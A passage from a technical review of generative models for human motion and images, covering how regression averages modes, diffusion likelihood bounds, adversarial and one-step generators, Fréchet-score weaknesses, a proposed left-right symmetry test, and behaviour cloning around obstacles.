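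We can treat a diffusion model as a VAE with a fixed encoder, which adds noise in many small steps, and a decoder that undoes one step at a time. The bound on the likelihood then contains one KL term per step, between two Gaussians of equal width. Such a KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance, so each term is a weighted squared error of the network's prediction. With infinitely many steps the terms add up to

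−log q(x) ≤ ½ ∫ (average of ‖x − prediction‖²) d(SNR) + terms that training does not change

where SNR = (1 − t)²/t² is the signal-to-noise ratio and the integral runs over all its values from 0 upwards.

In the waving example, the ideal network makes this integral term exactly ln 2 nats (about 0.69), the information in a coin flip between the two arms. A network that always outputs 0 has an error of 1 at every noise level, so its integral is infinite. Regression over all noise levels therefore penalises the constant averaging that regression from the prompt alone rewards.

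Most models don't train with exactly these weights. The usual loss, squared error on z − x, gives the prediction error a weight of 1/t², while the bound gives it (1 − t)/t³. The bound therefore puts nine times as much weight on the error at t = 0.1 as the usual loss does, and a ninth as much at t = 0.9. A network with unlimited capacity reaches the same solution with either set of weights, because the conditional mean minimises the error at each noise level, whatever its weight. When capacity is limited, the usual weights favour coarse decisions, such as which arm to raise, over fine detail.

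### When one prediction is enough

In *GENMO*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model both to reconstruct motion from video and to generate it from text or music. They first trained a separate model for each task and compared its predictions across 50 denoising steps. The first prediction from a video already resembled the later ones, while predictions from a text prompt varied much more from step to step.

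A video nearly determines the motion, so the average of all compatible motions is close to the true one. For video, Li and colleagues therefore add a regression loss, which trains the network to match the recording in a single prediction from the highest noise level. They call this maximum likelihood estimation, and regression is the special case of it that assumes a fixed-width Gaussian. For text and music, they use only the diffusion loss.

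On a benchmark of videos from moving cameras, the average error in joint position was 282 mm with both losses, 300 mm with regression alone and 308 mm with diffusion alone. They also varied the number of sampling steps:

| Sampling steps | Joint error from video | FID from text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280.0 mm | 0.260 ± 0.101 |
| 5 | 274.9 mm | 0.231 ± 0.091 |
| 50 | 278.7 mm | 0.216 ± 0.119 |

For video, the number of steps hardly matters, as expected. For text, more steps seem to help, but the differences are smaller than the stated spreads. The evidence that text prompts need the full sampler is therefore weak, even though the theory predicts a half-raised wave from a single step. Perhaps most text descriptions in the test set determine the motion fairly closely, or perhaps this FID is not sensitive to averaging. Measuring the height difference between the two arms after one step and after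 50 would help distinguish these explanations.

### What real networks still average

Lin and colleagues point out in their work on continuous adversarial flow models that a denoiser that exactly minimized the training loss on a finite dataset would generate only the training samples. The network generates new samples because it cannot fit that solution exactly, so the loss matters because it affects which errors the network makes. Squared error penalizes errors equally in all directions of the data space, including those that lead away from realistic images.

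Most diffusion models compensate with guidance. The sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

with w above 1. Gladstone and colleagues interpret this as a push away from the conditional mean, because the prediction without the prompt averages over even more possibilities. They cite autoguidance as support, a variant that pushes away from a deliberately worse version of the same model.

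Guidance can't choose an arm when the prompt and the data are both balanced, because the predictions from pure noise are then symmetric both with and without the prompt. But it can exaggerate an imbalance. Suppose 90% of the clips for a prompt show the right arm (+1), while clips in general are balanced. From pure noise, the prediction is 0.8 with the prompt and 0 without it, so a guidance weight of w = 1.5 gives 1.2, which is beyond any real wave. Later steps bring such samples back to +1, and more than 90% of all samples end there.

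Continuous adversarial flow models replace the squared error with a discriminator. At each noisy sample, the generator predicts a direction of movement, and the discriminator learns to distinguish it from the direction given by a recording. The discriminator's score for a direction is the rate at which a learned function changes along it. This score is linear in the direction, apart from a constant, so at equilibrium the generator still predicts the average direction. The adversarial loss therefore has the same ideal solution as the squared error and changes only how a network of limited capacity deviates from it.

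Lin and colleagues applied this loss for 10 epochs, without guidance, to two already trained models, SiT and JiT. SiT generates compressed images that a decoder then expands, while JiT generates pixels directly.

| Model | FID before | 10 more epochs of squared error | 10 epochs with the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 |
| JiT | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 |

The middle column is the control, and it shows that the extra training alone did not bring the gain.

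### Why fewer steps bring the average back

Sampling in many steps is slow, so researchers try to use fewer. With the ideal denoiser for the waving example, equal steps give these results:

| Steps | Samples between −0.7 and +0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.1% |

With one step, the sampler outputs the network's first prediction, which is always 0. With two steps, it turns the noise value z into tanh(z), which varies smoothly from one wave to the other. The network is perfect in this example, so the averaging comes entirely from the sampler.

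An alternative is to train a new network to directly predict the end point of the many-step sampler's path. The regression target is then unambiguous, because the path from each noise vector has one end point. In the waving example, though, the end point jumps from −1 to +1 as the noise value passes 0, and a network of limited capacity smooths that jump. Lin and colleagues, in their work on adversarial flow models, attribute the somewhat blurry results of few-step models trained with pointwise losses to limited capacity. They add that many of the best few-step models still use adversarial training for final refinement.

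### One step with a discriminator

An adversarial flow model is a one-step GAN with a penalty on the distance between each noise vector and its output. The GAN loss alone does not determine which noise becomes which output. For example, positive noise could become right-arm waves and negative noise left-arm waves, or the reverse, or noise values near 0 could become one wave and those far from 0 the other. The average squared distances are 0.40, 3.60 and 2.00, so the penalty selects the first mapping, which the many-step sampler also produces.

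The penalty is smallest when the generator returns its noise unchanged, so a large weight on it distorts the outputs, but training can get stuck if the weight is small. Lin and colleagues therefore lower the weight during training. When they trained an ordinary GAN with a standard transformer, it diverged.

On ImageNet at 256 pixels, the 28-layer model reached an FID of 2.38 in one step. One-step models with 56 and 112 layers reached 2.08 and 1.94, better than the 28-layer model did with the same compute in two and four steps. This supports the view that a one-step generator mainly needs enough capacity.

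### Distillation by reverse KL

Distribution matching distillation trains a few-step student to match the output distribution of a many-step teacher by minimising the reverse KL. A second diffusion model keeps training on the student's samples as they change. The difference between the teacher's predictions and the second model's gives the direction in which the teacher's density rises relative to the student's. The gradient of an ideal discriminator gives the same direction, so the method resembles a GAN without a discriminator.

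It also shares a GAN's preference for one mode. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, give an exact result for a teacher whose modes do not overlap. If the student can reproduce only one of them, its reverse KL is

−log(weight of the chosen mode)

so the most common mode wins. If the teacher makes 70% left-arm waves, a left-arm student has a reverse KL of 0.36 and a right-arm student 1.20. With an even split both have 0.69, and the choice is arbitrary. The student can also prefer the rarer wave if it reproduces that wave better by more than 0.85 nats. A student that can represent both waves should still produce both, so the result depends on limited capacity, like the earlier example of a single Gaussian.

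Zhang and colleagues also report that distilled video models often show weakened motion, but their measurements support this only in part. On a score for how much the videos move, a small teacher got 67 and its distilled student 71, while a larger teacher got 69 and its student 64. Their remedy compares the student with the teacher on how similar the videos in a batch are to each other and how similar the frames within a video are. It raised the students' scores to 86 and 81, far above the teachers', so on this score it adds motion but does not match the teacher's distribution more closely.

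### One step without a discriminator

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, introduce W-Flow, which compares whole batches directly. Each training step has three parts:

1. Match a batch of generated samples to a batch of real ones at the lowest total distance, so that every real sample receives an equal share.
2. Move each generated sample towards its real matches and away from its matches in a second generated batch.
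3. Train the generator by squared error to output the moved samples.

The equal shares in the first part help with coverage. If the generator makes only right-arm waves and the data are balanced, about half of the generated samples must be paired with left-arm recordings, so they move toward left-arm waves. An ideal discriminator would give the same samples almost no gradient in that direction.

A generator that always outputs exactly 0 is again at an unstable balance point, because it matches both waves equally. The matching is slightly soft. At the default softness of 0.05, a sample at 0.01 would match right-arm waves 60% of the time, so its target would be about 0.2 and it would quickly move away from the average.

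W-Flow reached an FID of 1.29 in one step. In a test where 95% of the training faces were of older people and 5% were of children, it still generated children. The Drifting Model, an earlier one-step method that moves samples by attraction and repulsion, generated almost none. W-Flow measures distances in the feature space of a pretrained network and builds guidance into training, which complicates the comparison with other generators.

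### Training on the best of several attempts

Gladstone and colleagues propose a simpler change to regression in Explorative Modeling. For each recording, the generator makes K candidates from different noise vectors, and only the closest one receives a training signal:

loss = smallest of ‖x − G(z₁)‖², …, ‖x − G(z_K)‖²

This is ordinary regression when K = 1. With more candidates, one can cover left-arm waves and another right-arm waves, because neither has to match every recording.

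Several earlier methods used versions of this idea. Multiple choice learning trained a group of predictors and updated only the best one for each example. Social GAN, a 2018 model of how pedestrians move, used the same principle, under the name "variety loss", together with a discriminator. Li and Malik's implicit maximum likelihood estimation, described earlier, searches one shared pool of samples, whereas Explorative Modeling draws new candidates for each recording.

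We can work out the best generator for the waving example exactly. Rank its possible outputs from lowest to highest, with u running from 0 to 1. A right-arm recording trains the highest of the K candidates, and a left-arm recording trains the lowest. The output at rank u is therefore an average of +1 and −1 with weights u^(K−1) and (1 − u)^(K−1):

G(u) = [u^(K−1) − (1 − u)^(K−1)] / [u^(K−1) + (1 − u)^(K−1)]

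| Candidates K | Outputs between −0.7 and +0.7 | Cost of a training step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 4 |
| 25 | 4% | 9 |

With two candidates, the outputs spread evenly from −1 to +1. The bridging samples persist because sometimes all K candidates land on the wrong arm, and an output in the middle then gives a lower loss. Gladstone and colleagues describe this hedging in their proofs and note that it disappears if the generator has a fixed set of codes and tries every one for each recording.

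With a large K, training also barely corrects wrong proportions. If a generator makes 90% right-arm waves, 50 candidates almost always include at least one left-arm wave. Its expected loss is therefore about 0.01, compared with 1 for always producing the average.

### Is this still likelihood training?

If we smooth the minimum slightly, the loss becomes the negative log-likelihood of a mixture of K Gaussians, one around each candidate. Regression is the case K = 1. The objective is the same for every K and only the model becomes richer as K grows, which supports the earlier conclusion that the averaging comes from misspecification.

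Gladstone and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call Mode Forcing. They argue that generative modelling is about designing regression losses whose best answer is a mode instead of an average. Diffusion and autoregressive models do this by splitting generation into steps, each with nearly one right answer. Explorative Modeling does it by searching during training. Their main argument against the likelihood explanation is that a reverse version of Explorative Modeling, which moves each generated sample towards the closest of K recordings, still settles on modes although it is not likelihood training. But this version corresponds to the reverse KL, so it can collapse without an added reward for variety.

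The two accounts agree on the calculations. For one-step regression, "generative expressivity", the number of modes that a loss lets the model capture, is what statisticians would call the richness of the model family. The term is less helpful for diffusion models, whose ideal solution can have any number of modes. Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the limited expressivity to the individual predictions at each step.

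### What exploration adds in practice

The method can also improve existing diffusion models by trying several noise vectors for each image at a given noise level and training on the one with the lowest loss. For small ImageNet models, FID fell from 62.5 with one candidate to 57.8 with two and 54.6 with 25, so the second candidate gave more than half of the gain.

Adding a second noise candidate to one of the strongest many-step diffusion recipes lowered its FID without guidance from 1.55 to 1.43. With guidance, its FID was slightly worse (1.19 against 1.16), but an average over six feature networks improved. Exploration reached the baseline's final quality with 4.1 times less computation. It is less clear why exploration helps diffusion models than why it helps one-step models, because choosing the noise by its loss changes which noise the network trains on. Gladstone and colleagues leave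 this analysis to future work.

The robot control experiments used Explorative Modeling alone, with ten candidates. The table compares its success rates on tasks learned from human demonstrations with those of Diffusion Policy, which generates robot actions by diffusion.

| Task | Diffusion Policy, 100 network passes | Explorative Modeling, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 100% |
| Can | 100% | 100% |
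| Square | 94% | 96% |
| Transport | 72% | 74% |
| Tool Hang | 86% | 86% |

The differences of two points are too small to favour either method, but equal success with a hundredth of the network passes is a substantial result. In maze planning, the method with fewer passes averaged 130.0 against 127.2 for a diffusion planner, using 2.3 passes instead of 192. It scored lower on the medium-sized maze, at 122.9 against 128.5.

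These tasks probably have few modes, but long motion clips can have many because separate choices multiply. Ten independent choices between two options give 1,024 combinations, and the best of ten random candidates matches a recording on only about 7.4 of the ten choices. Training still pulls the generator towards an average on the rest. Gladstone and colleagues likewise consider one-step image generation with this method to require too much computation, since K has to grow with the number of modes.

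### Is a discriminator necessary?

Han and colleagues list the FIDs of many generators on ImageNet at 256 pixels, with guidance where it applies. The table adds the deepest adversarial flow model. The improved version of MeanFlow uses regression to learn the average direction along the sampling path.

| Generator | Sampling steps | Trained with a discriminator | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 1 | yes | 2.30 |
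| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | 1 | yes | 1.94 |
| Improved MeanFlow | 1 | no | 1.72 |
| Drifting Model | 1 | no | 1.54 |
| W-Flow | 1 | no | 1.29 |
| Diffusion transformer (RAE recipe) | 50 | no | 1.13 |

Image generators can therefore avoid averaging without adversarial scoring, even in a single step. W-Flow's test with the children's faces indicates that these generators can also be sharp without dropping modes.

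Some of these systems still depend on a discriminator, however. W-Flow generates compressed images and expands them with latent diffusion's decoder, which was trained with a discriminator. That training may account for some of the fine detail that improves FID. JiT has no decoder, so its results can't be explained this way, and with guidance it reaches an FID of 1.86 in many steps.

Adversarial post-training halved JiT's unguided FID but lowered its guided FID only from 1.86 to 1.80. SiT's guided FID fell more, from 2.06 to 1.53. Much of the error that the discriminator corrects in these models is therefore error that guidance already reduces, at least as far as FID can measure it.

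## What has been measured in generated human motion?

Motion generators that give one answer per input tend to settle into a mean pose or slide their feet. However, viewers have rated motion from a flexible model trained by likelihood as almost as natural as recorded motion. Adding a discriminator has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. The evidence on left-right symmetry is indirect, and interpreting it requires knowing how symmetrically real people move.

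### How symmetric is a real walk?

Human walking is measurably asymmetric. *Temporal and spatial couplings in the dynamics of human walking and running* (Ankaralı, 2026) analysed seven public datasets with 71 people, 16 of whom both walked and ran. It took the joint angles and their rates of change at every heel strike and mirrored the right steps, so a perfectly symmetric walker would have the same average pose on both sides.

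The two average poses differed by 1.8 times the normal step-to-step variation in the sagittal plane, which contains forward and vertical movement, and by 3.6 times in the frontal plane, which contains sideways movement. Two random halves of the same side's steps differed by only 0.2 times that variation. Ankaralı then fitted models that predict each step from the previous one, and kept the simplest model that predicted held-out steps about as well as the best. This procedure chose a model with separate average poses for left and right in 82 of 85 cases in the sagittal plane and 65 of 85 in the frontal plane. The 16 people who both walked and ran count as two cases each. Sensor placement may explain part of the left-right difference, since a marker slightly too high on one knee shifts every angle measured on that side.

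Each step's dependence on the previous one is much closer to symmetric. Models with separate left and right rules for this dependence did better in only 4 of the 85 cases in one plane and 5 in the other, mostly for runners on the bends of a track.

Ankaralı, Sefati and colleagues (2014) found something similar in *Walking dynamics are symmetric (enough)*, a study of eight healthy young adults on a treadmill. A model fitted to left steps predicted other left steps better than a model fitted to right steps did, so the two sides differ. But a model fitted to both sides, with one side mirrored, predicted better still, probably because it had twice as much data.

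This supports using mirror augmentation to get more data on how one step leads to the next, but the augmented data doesn't accurately represent any one person. Ankaralı and colleagues subtracted each side's average pose before pooling the steps. Mirror augmentation pools the average poses too, so individual walkers' asymmetries cancel out in the mean. A generator that produces only perfectly symmetric walks is therefore slightly wrong, even if the legs swing properly.

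At most moments in a walk, one leg is forward and the other back, so symmetry can't be measured by comparing the legs at the same instant. In *A Convolution-Based Gait Asymmetry Metric for Inter-Limb Synergistic Coordination*, Fukino and Tachibana (2025) shift one ankle's speed by half a stride before correlating it with the other's. For five healthy men, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.98 in normal walking and 0.42 to 0.80 when they walked lopsidedly on purpose. Correlation doesn't depend on amplitude, so this measure would miss averaging. A walk that has lost half its leg swing can still score close to 1.

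### Generators with a single answer

*Adversarial Attention for Human Motion Synthesis* (Malek-Podjaski and Deligianni, 2022) compared an LSTM (a recurrent network) trained with squared error to a Wasserstein GAN. Each model extended a short recording of knocking, lifting, throwing or walking, then kept extending its own output. The LSTM's motion started very close to the recording, but its joint angles soon shrank and it settled into a mean pose. This was visible within 70 frames (2.3 seconds). The GAN's motion stayed realistic in sequences of 10 and 30 seconds.

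Besides its different loss, the GAN had an attention module, which relates distant moments of a motion, and extra penalties on changes in bone length and on jumps between the recorded and generated parts. Its motion got worse when Malek-Podjaski and Deligianni removed the attention module or the penalties, so the critic's score was not enough by itself. In their formulas the generator has no random input, so although it can avoid the mean pose, it cannot produce two different continuations of the same start, as the earlier analysis of GANs without noise predicts.

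In speech-driven gesture generation, the usual accuracy scores can hide averaging. Li and colleagues note in Audio2Gestures that a figure standing still in the dataset's mean pose can score well on both average joint error and the share of joints that fall within a set tolerance of their recorded positions.

Speech2Gesture, the system from *Learning Individual Styles of Conversational Gesture*, has also been retrained without its discriminator, which makes it a pure regression model. Variety was measured by cutting each generated motion into 50-frame clips and computing the average distance between the clips. On 3D recordings of one speaker, the regression model scored 5.99, close to the 6.32 of Audio2Gestures, a VAE designed to give several gestures for the same speech. So a model that gives only one motion for each speech input can still move with the rhythm of the voice, even if it averages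 the parts of the motion that the voice doesn't determine.

### A flow trained by exact likelihood

Henter, Alexanderson and Beskow (*MoGlow*, 2020) blame the poor samples of older probabilistic motion models on restrictive distributions such as Gaussians, not on likelihood training. Their model is a normalising flow that generates motion one pose at a time. It turns random noise into each pose through 16 invertible steps, which depend on the last ten frames and the path the figure has to follow.

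Early versions of Henter and colleagues' model relied too much on the previous poses and ignored the path, so figures ran on the spot. The team fixed this by hiding most of the earlier frames during training, 95% of them in the final model.

MoGlow was trained on human and dog locomotion, with a mirrored copy of every motion. Crowdworkers rated the naturalness of short stick-figure clips from 1 to 5. Some clips followed paths from held-out recordings, and others followed invented paths.

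| Source of the motion | People, recorded paths | People, invented paths | Dogs, recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 4.27 | – | 4.25 |
| LSTM, squared error | 3.10 | 1.9 | 2.81 |
| VAE | 3.95 | 3.1 | 3.55 |
| QuaterNet (specialised for human walking) | 4.21 | – | – |
| MoGlow | 4.17 | 4.0 | 3.71 |

MoGlow was significantly better than the LSTM but not the VAE on recorded human paths, and it was better than both on invented paths. For dogs, the recordings were still clearly better than MoGlow's output.

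The drop on invented paths is consistent with averaging in time. Henter and colleagues suspect that a recorded path contains traces of the footfalls, which the LSTM and the VAE used as cues. Invented paths are smooth and lack these traces, so a regression network has to average over all phases of the step cycle.

Foot sliding shows a similar pattern. Henter and colleagues counted a foot as planted while its speed stayed below a threshold, and raised the threshold until it captured 95% of the footsteps. The resulting threshold was 5 cm per second for both recorded human motion and MoGlow, 7 for the VAE and 8 for the LSTM. The extra sliding is far below the 0.4 metres per second calculated earlier for two walkers a quarter-cycle apart, presumably because most of the phase can be inferred from the recorded paths. For dogs, this threshold did not separate the models, although the LSTM produced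 only 216 detectable footsteps, against 290 in the recordings.

MoGlow trains by likelihood, the VAE by a bound on it, and the LSTM by a squared error that amounts to it. Models that can represent more flexible distributions get higher ratings, which supports the earlier conclusion that misspecification causes the averaging. Although MoGlow's training data were exactly balanced between left and right, its walks looked nearly as natural as recordings.

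The comparison was uneven, however. MoGlow had 74 million parameters for human motion, while the LSTM had 1 million and the VAE had 4 million, and the LSTM did not receive its own previous poses. When Henter and colleagues removed the previous poses from MoGlow, its rating fell to 2.86, below the LSTM's 3.10, so exact likelihood training alone was not enough to beat the LSTM. They also did not test a GAN, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a discriminator would have done better.

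Flows can also fail in other ways. Li and colleagues trained StyleGestures, a flow that generates gestures from speech, and ran it for 5,000 frames, though its developers had tested it on at most 400. It got stuck in fixed poses and had the lowest variety score in the comparison, 2.34. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate as the model continues its own output, which is a different cause from the averaging produced by a regression loss.

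### What a discriminator adds

Four experiments compare a motion generator with and without a discriminator and leave the rest of the system largely unchanged:

- Maeda and Ukita (2022), in *MotionAug*, trained a VAE on a small set of punches, kicks and walks. They used four performers for training and a fifth for testing, and rotated the roles.
- Li and colleagues trained Speech2Gesture both ways on the 3D recordings and on 2D poses extracted from videos of another speaker.
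- Punjwani and Heck (2024), in *Large Body Language Models*, removed the discriminator from LBLM-AVA, a diffusion model that generates gestures from text, audio and video.
- Uchida, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *MoLA*, trained the VAE of a text-to-motion system with two kinds of discriminator and with none. A diffusion model then generates the VAE's codes.

The Fréchet scores in the table are FID applied to motion features. Each row uses its own scale, so only the two numbers within a row can be compared with each other.

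| Generator | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionAug's VAE | Difference from test motions (lower is better) | 1.94 | 1.37 |
| Speech2Gesture, 3D | Joint error (lower is better) | 7.71 | 24.68 |
| Speech2Gesture, 3D | Variety | 5.99 | 2.46 |
| Speech2Gesture, 2D | Joint error (lower is better) | 0.74 | 1.08 |
| Speech2Gesture, 2D | Variety | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| LBLM-AVA | Fréchet gesture distance (lower is better) | 1.25 | 1.12 |
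| LBLM-AVA | Variety | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| MoLA, ordinary GAN | FID (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.141 |
| MoLA, modified GAN (SAN) | FID (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.115 |

The two Speech2Gesture results contradict each other. On the 2D data, the discriminator increased variety and reduced accuracy somewhat, as one would expect if it moved the model away from the average. On the 3D data, it reduced variety by more than half and produced many invalid poses. Li and colleagues tried several learning rates and suspect unstable training, so the 3D result probably reflects a failed GAN more than the effect of a working one. Trembling and broken poses also raise the variety score, so a higher score isn't always better.

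Maeda and Ukita also trained a GAN without a VAE, and it often produced figures that hardly moved. Its motions differed from the test motions by 4.28, more than twice as much as the plain VAE's did. Researchers usually attribute static motion to regression, but Maeda and Ukita blame the small dataset and the instability of GAN training.

Changing how codes were sampled helped Maeda and Ukita's VAE more than the discriminator did. When there are few recordings, they leave much of the distribution from which a VAE draws its codes empty, and codes from the empty regions decode to over-smoothed motion. Maeda and Ukita instead drew codes from the neighbourhood of similar training motions. This lowered the difference from 1.94 to 0.85, and adding the discriminator lowered it to 0.20.

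MoLA's discriminators hardly changed how accurately the VAE rebuilt a recorded motion. The average joint error was 29.3 without a discriminator, 29.5 with the ordinary GAN and 29.3 with the modified one, while the reconstruction FID improved from 0.038 to 0.032 and 0.030, respectively. As in latent diffusion for images, the discriminator corrects only fine detail. The VAE's code already determines which arm moves, so the experiment doesn't test whether a discriminator prevents a half-raised wave.

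The gains from discriminators in LBLM-AVA and MoLA are small, and neither ablation includes the variation across repeated training runs. Both systems also generate motion by diffusion, which already avoids producing averaged motions.

### Why a Fréchet score can miss averaging

A discriminator's score would favour adversarially trained generators, because they have learned to raise that kind of score. The scores above don't have this problem. A fair way to evaluate with a discriminator is to train a separate one that no generator learned from, as Danihelka and colleagues did for their flows.

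Fréchet scores have a different weakness. They reduce each set of motions to the mean and covariance of its features. With a single feature, the score is

(difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

The table gives the Fréchet distance in the waving example for two possible features. The position x indicates which arm waves, and x² indicates how far the motion is from the midpoint but not on which side.

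| Generator | Distance using x | Distance using x² |
|---|---|---|
| Both waves equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Broad Gaussian | 0 | 1.51 |
| Always the average, with a scatter of 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| 90% right-arm waves | 0.80 | 0 |
| Only right-arm waves | 1.82 | 0 |

With x as the feature, the broad Gaussian gets a perfect score, although most of its samples are not realistic waves. The generator that always averages scores about the same as one that makes only realistic waves but favours the right arm. With x² as the feature, both kinds of averaging show clearly in the score, but a generator that never uses the left arm gets a perfect score.

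Real scores use many features, so they can combine both kinds of sensitivity. But the result depends on what the feature network has learned, and motion has no standard network. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* that gesture researchers often train their own networks without testing whether the features match what people notice. One publicly available network was trained on a dataset with few gestures. The scores also depend on the number of samples, which differs between papers. Li and colleagues average their features over the whole clip before computing the distance, which discards much of the timing.

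Fréchet scores also pool all prompts. If a generator always uses the left arm for "a person waves" and always the right arm for "someone is waving", the pooled motions contain both arms in the right proportion, even though neither prompt produces both. Multimodality, the average distance between motions generated for the same prompt, is meant to measure variation within a prompt, and a better FID doesn't imply a higher multimodality. In MoLA's comparison of text-to-motion systems, MoMask had the best FID, 0.045, but a multimodality of only 1.24. *Human Motion Diffusion Model* had a much worse FID, 0.544, and a multimodality of 2.80. It isn't clear which multimodality is closer to that of real motion, because the comparison gives no value for real motion and broken motions raise the score.

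Scores based on the nearest match can also fail. Maeda and Ukita measured how far each test motion was from the closest generated one, allowing for differences in timing. Their GAN, which produced nearly static motions, scored 2.90, slightly better than the 2.92 of the real training motions. The generated set was ten times as large, which makes a close match more likely.

### What human ratings add

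Viewers can notice a floating walk or a lifeless pose regardless of which features a network has learned. Nagy and colleagues report that no automatic gesture score agreed strongly with human opinion in recent validation experiments, and they treat human ratings as the standard. But ratings from different papers are hard to combine. Of the 276 possible pairs among 24 recent gesture models, the original papers compared only 19 directly with human raters. Questions, characters and clip selection also differ between papers.

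Raters also tend to mix up how human a motion looks with how well it fits the speech. The GENEA Challenge, a recurring competition between gesture generators, collects separate ratings for the two, but in the 2020 edition, real motion taken from different speech scored higher for fit than every synthetic system. Later editions therefore show raters two clips from the same source, only one of which belongs to the speech. If a generator makes nearly the same average gesture for every sentence, raters should show no preference between its two clips, even if both look human.

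In *A Unified Editing Method for Co-Speech Gesture Generation via Diffusion Inversion*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2024) made generated gestures more symmetric by adjusting a diffusion model's starting noise. They measured symmetry by the squared difference between the left and right joint rotations of the upper body. For comparison, they mirrored the right half of the body onto the left, which gives exact symmetry.

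Raters compared the copies in pairs with clips from two versions of the noise method. The copies won only 15% of the comparisons for looking human and 40% of those for achieving the symmetry. Since an exact copy is perfectly symmetric, raters evidently judged the overall impression. The low score for looking human suggests that viewers dislike exact symmetry, but copying half a body can also cause other faults, such as hands that pass through each other.

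To detect a collapsed generator, raters would have to compare several clips for the same prompt.

### A test of the symmetry claim

None of these experiments measures left-right symmetry in one motion generator trained under both objectives. The claim that likelihood training produces symmetric motion therefore rests on the proof about the conditional mean and on indirect evidence, mainly that regression models produce mean poses and sliding feet. Zhao and colleagues' measure would not settle the question, because squaring removes the sign, which hides a collapse onto one arm.

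To separate the cases, we can scale the signed left-right difference introduced earlier and look at its value for every clip instead of its average. Let h_L and h_R be the largest angles by which the left and right arms rise above their resting position during the clip. Then

s = (h_L − h_R) / (h_L + h_R)

is +1 for a left-arm wave, −1 for a right-arm wave and 0 when both arms rise equally. The sum h_L + h_R is worth reporting too, because s is also 0 for someone who cheers with both arms. The table assumes that a real wave lifts one arm by 90 degrees.

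| Generator | Values of s | Sum of the two angles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on balanced data | Half at −1, half at +1 | 90° |
| Averaging, on balanced data | All at 0 | 90° |
| Averaging, on data with 70% left-arm waves | All at +0.4 | 90° |
| Collapsed onto the left arm | All at +1 | 90° |
| Bridging samples | Spread from −1 to +1 | 90° |
| Arms hanging still | Undefined | 0° |
| Raising both arms fully | All at 0 | 180° |

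Real waves will scatter around these values because the other arm never hangs perfectly still. The reference should be the distribution of s in held-out recordings with the same description.

The test needs few clips to detect a total collapse, because a correct generator would use the same arm in ten out of ten clips only 0.2% of the time. Estimating the share of left-arm waves to within ten percentage points takes about 100 clips. If the generator makes a left-arm wave only once in 100 clips, about 300 clips are needed for a 95% chance of finding one.

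Walking is a poor prompt for this index because both legs swing equally far, so s is close to 0 even for a perfect walk. The distance by which one ankle leads the other is more useful for walking. It oscillates in a real walk and stays near zero if the generator has averaged a walk with its mirror image.

To separate the objective from the model, the experiment should train the same network in four ways on mirrored data. These are the predictions for "a person waves":

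| | Likelihood training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without a random input | All values at 0 | All values at −1 or all at +1 |
| With a random input | Both sides if the model can separate the waves, otherwise values in between | Both sides, or one side if it collapses |

Likelihood training without a random input means regression with squared error, while a network with a random input could be a flow. A second prompt, "a person waves with the left arm", is a control, for which every version should give values near +1. If the likelihood-trained network with a random input also produces both left-arm and right-arm waves for the prompt that names no side, the half-raised arms come from requiring a single output, not from the likelihood objective.

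## What happens when a robot or simulated body must carry out the motion?

An averaged action can drive a robot straight into an obstacle that every demonstrator avoided. In common robot benchmarks, however, regression does almost as well as generative models, because the demonstrations rarely contain two different actions for the same situation.

### Behaviour cloning and the obstacle

A policy maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recorded pairs of observations and actions, usually by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. This is likelihood training with a fixed-width Gaussian again, so the best policy outputs the average recorded action for each observation.

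Suppose demonstrators steer around an obstacle straight ahead, half to the left (−1) and half to the right (+1). A robot that outputs the average, 0, drives into the obstacle. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) gives a similar example of a car that goes straight when it should turn left or right.

Unlike a finished animation, though, a robot observes the result of each action and can correct its course. Suppose the demonstrators start at sideways positions scattered around the centre with a standard deviation of 10 cm, choose a side at random, and move sideways at 1 metre per second. After t seconds, the best single answer at position y (in metres) is a sideways speed of

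tanh(t · y / 0.01)

The average velocity is 0 everywhere at the start. A moment later, more right-going than left-going demonstrators have been slightly right of the centre, so the average there points right. A robot that starts 1 cm right of the centre is 36 cm to the right after half a second. If robots reach a 60 cm wide obstacle at that moment, the averaging policy hits it in 2% of runs, exactly as often as the demonstrators do. Diffusion samplers also rely on the fact that following the average velocity at every point and moment reproduces the whole distribution of positions.

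The calculation assumes a perfect network that reacts continuously. Many robots instead execute a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, before they observe again. If the policy plans the whole half-second at the start, its best plan is to go straight ahead, and it hits the obstacle in 99.7% of runs.

### Implicit behaviour cloning

Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, train a network to score actions instead of producing one. It takes an observation and a candidate action and returns a number E, the energy, and the robot carries out the action with the lowest energy. The energy can be low on both sides of the obstacle and high in the middle. Training compares each recorded action with random counterexamples:

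loss = −log [ e^(−E(recorded)) / (e^(−E(recorded)) + sum of e^(−E) over the counterexamples) ]

This estimates the negative log-likelihood of a model whose density is proportional to e^(−E), so the method is still likelihood training, but with a far richer family of distributions than a single Gaussian. Florence and colleagues compared it with squared error on a real robot arm, with 60 trials per method on each task.

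| Task | Implicit policy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Push a red block, then a green one, into assigned targets | 85% | 35% |
| Push both blocks into either target, in either order | 88% | 55% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm of tolerance | 83% | 7% |
| Sort blue blocks from yellow ones | 48% | 20% |

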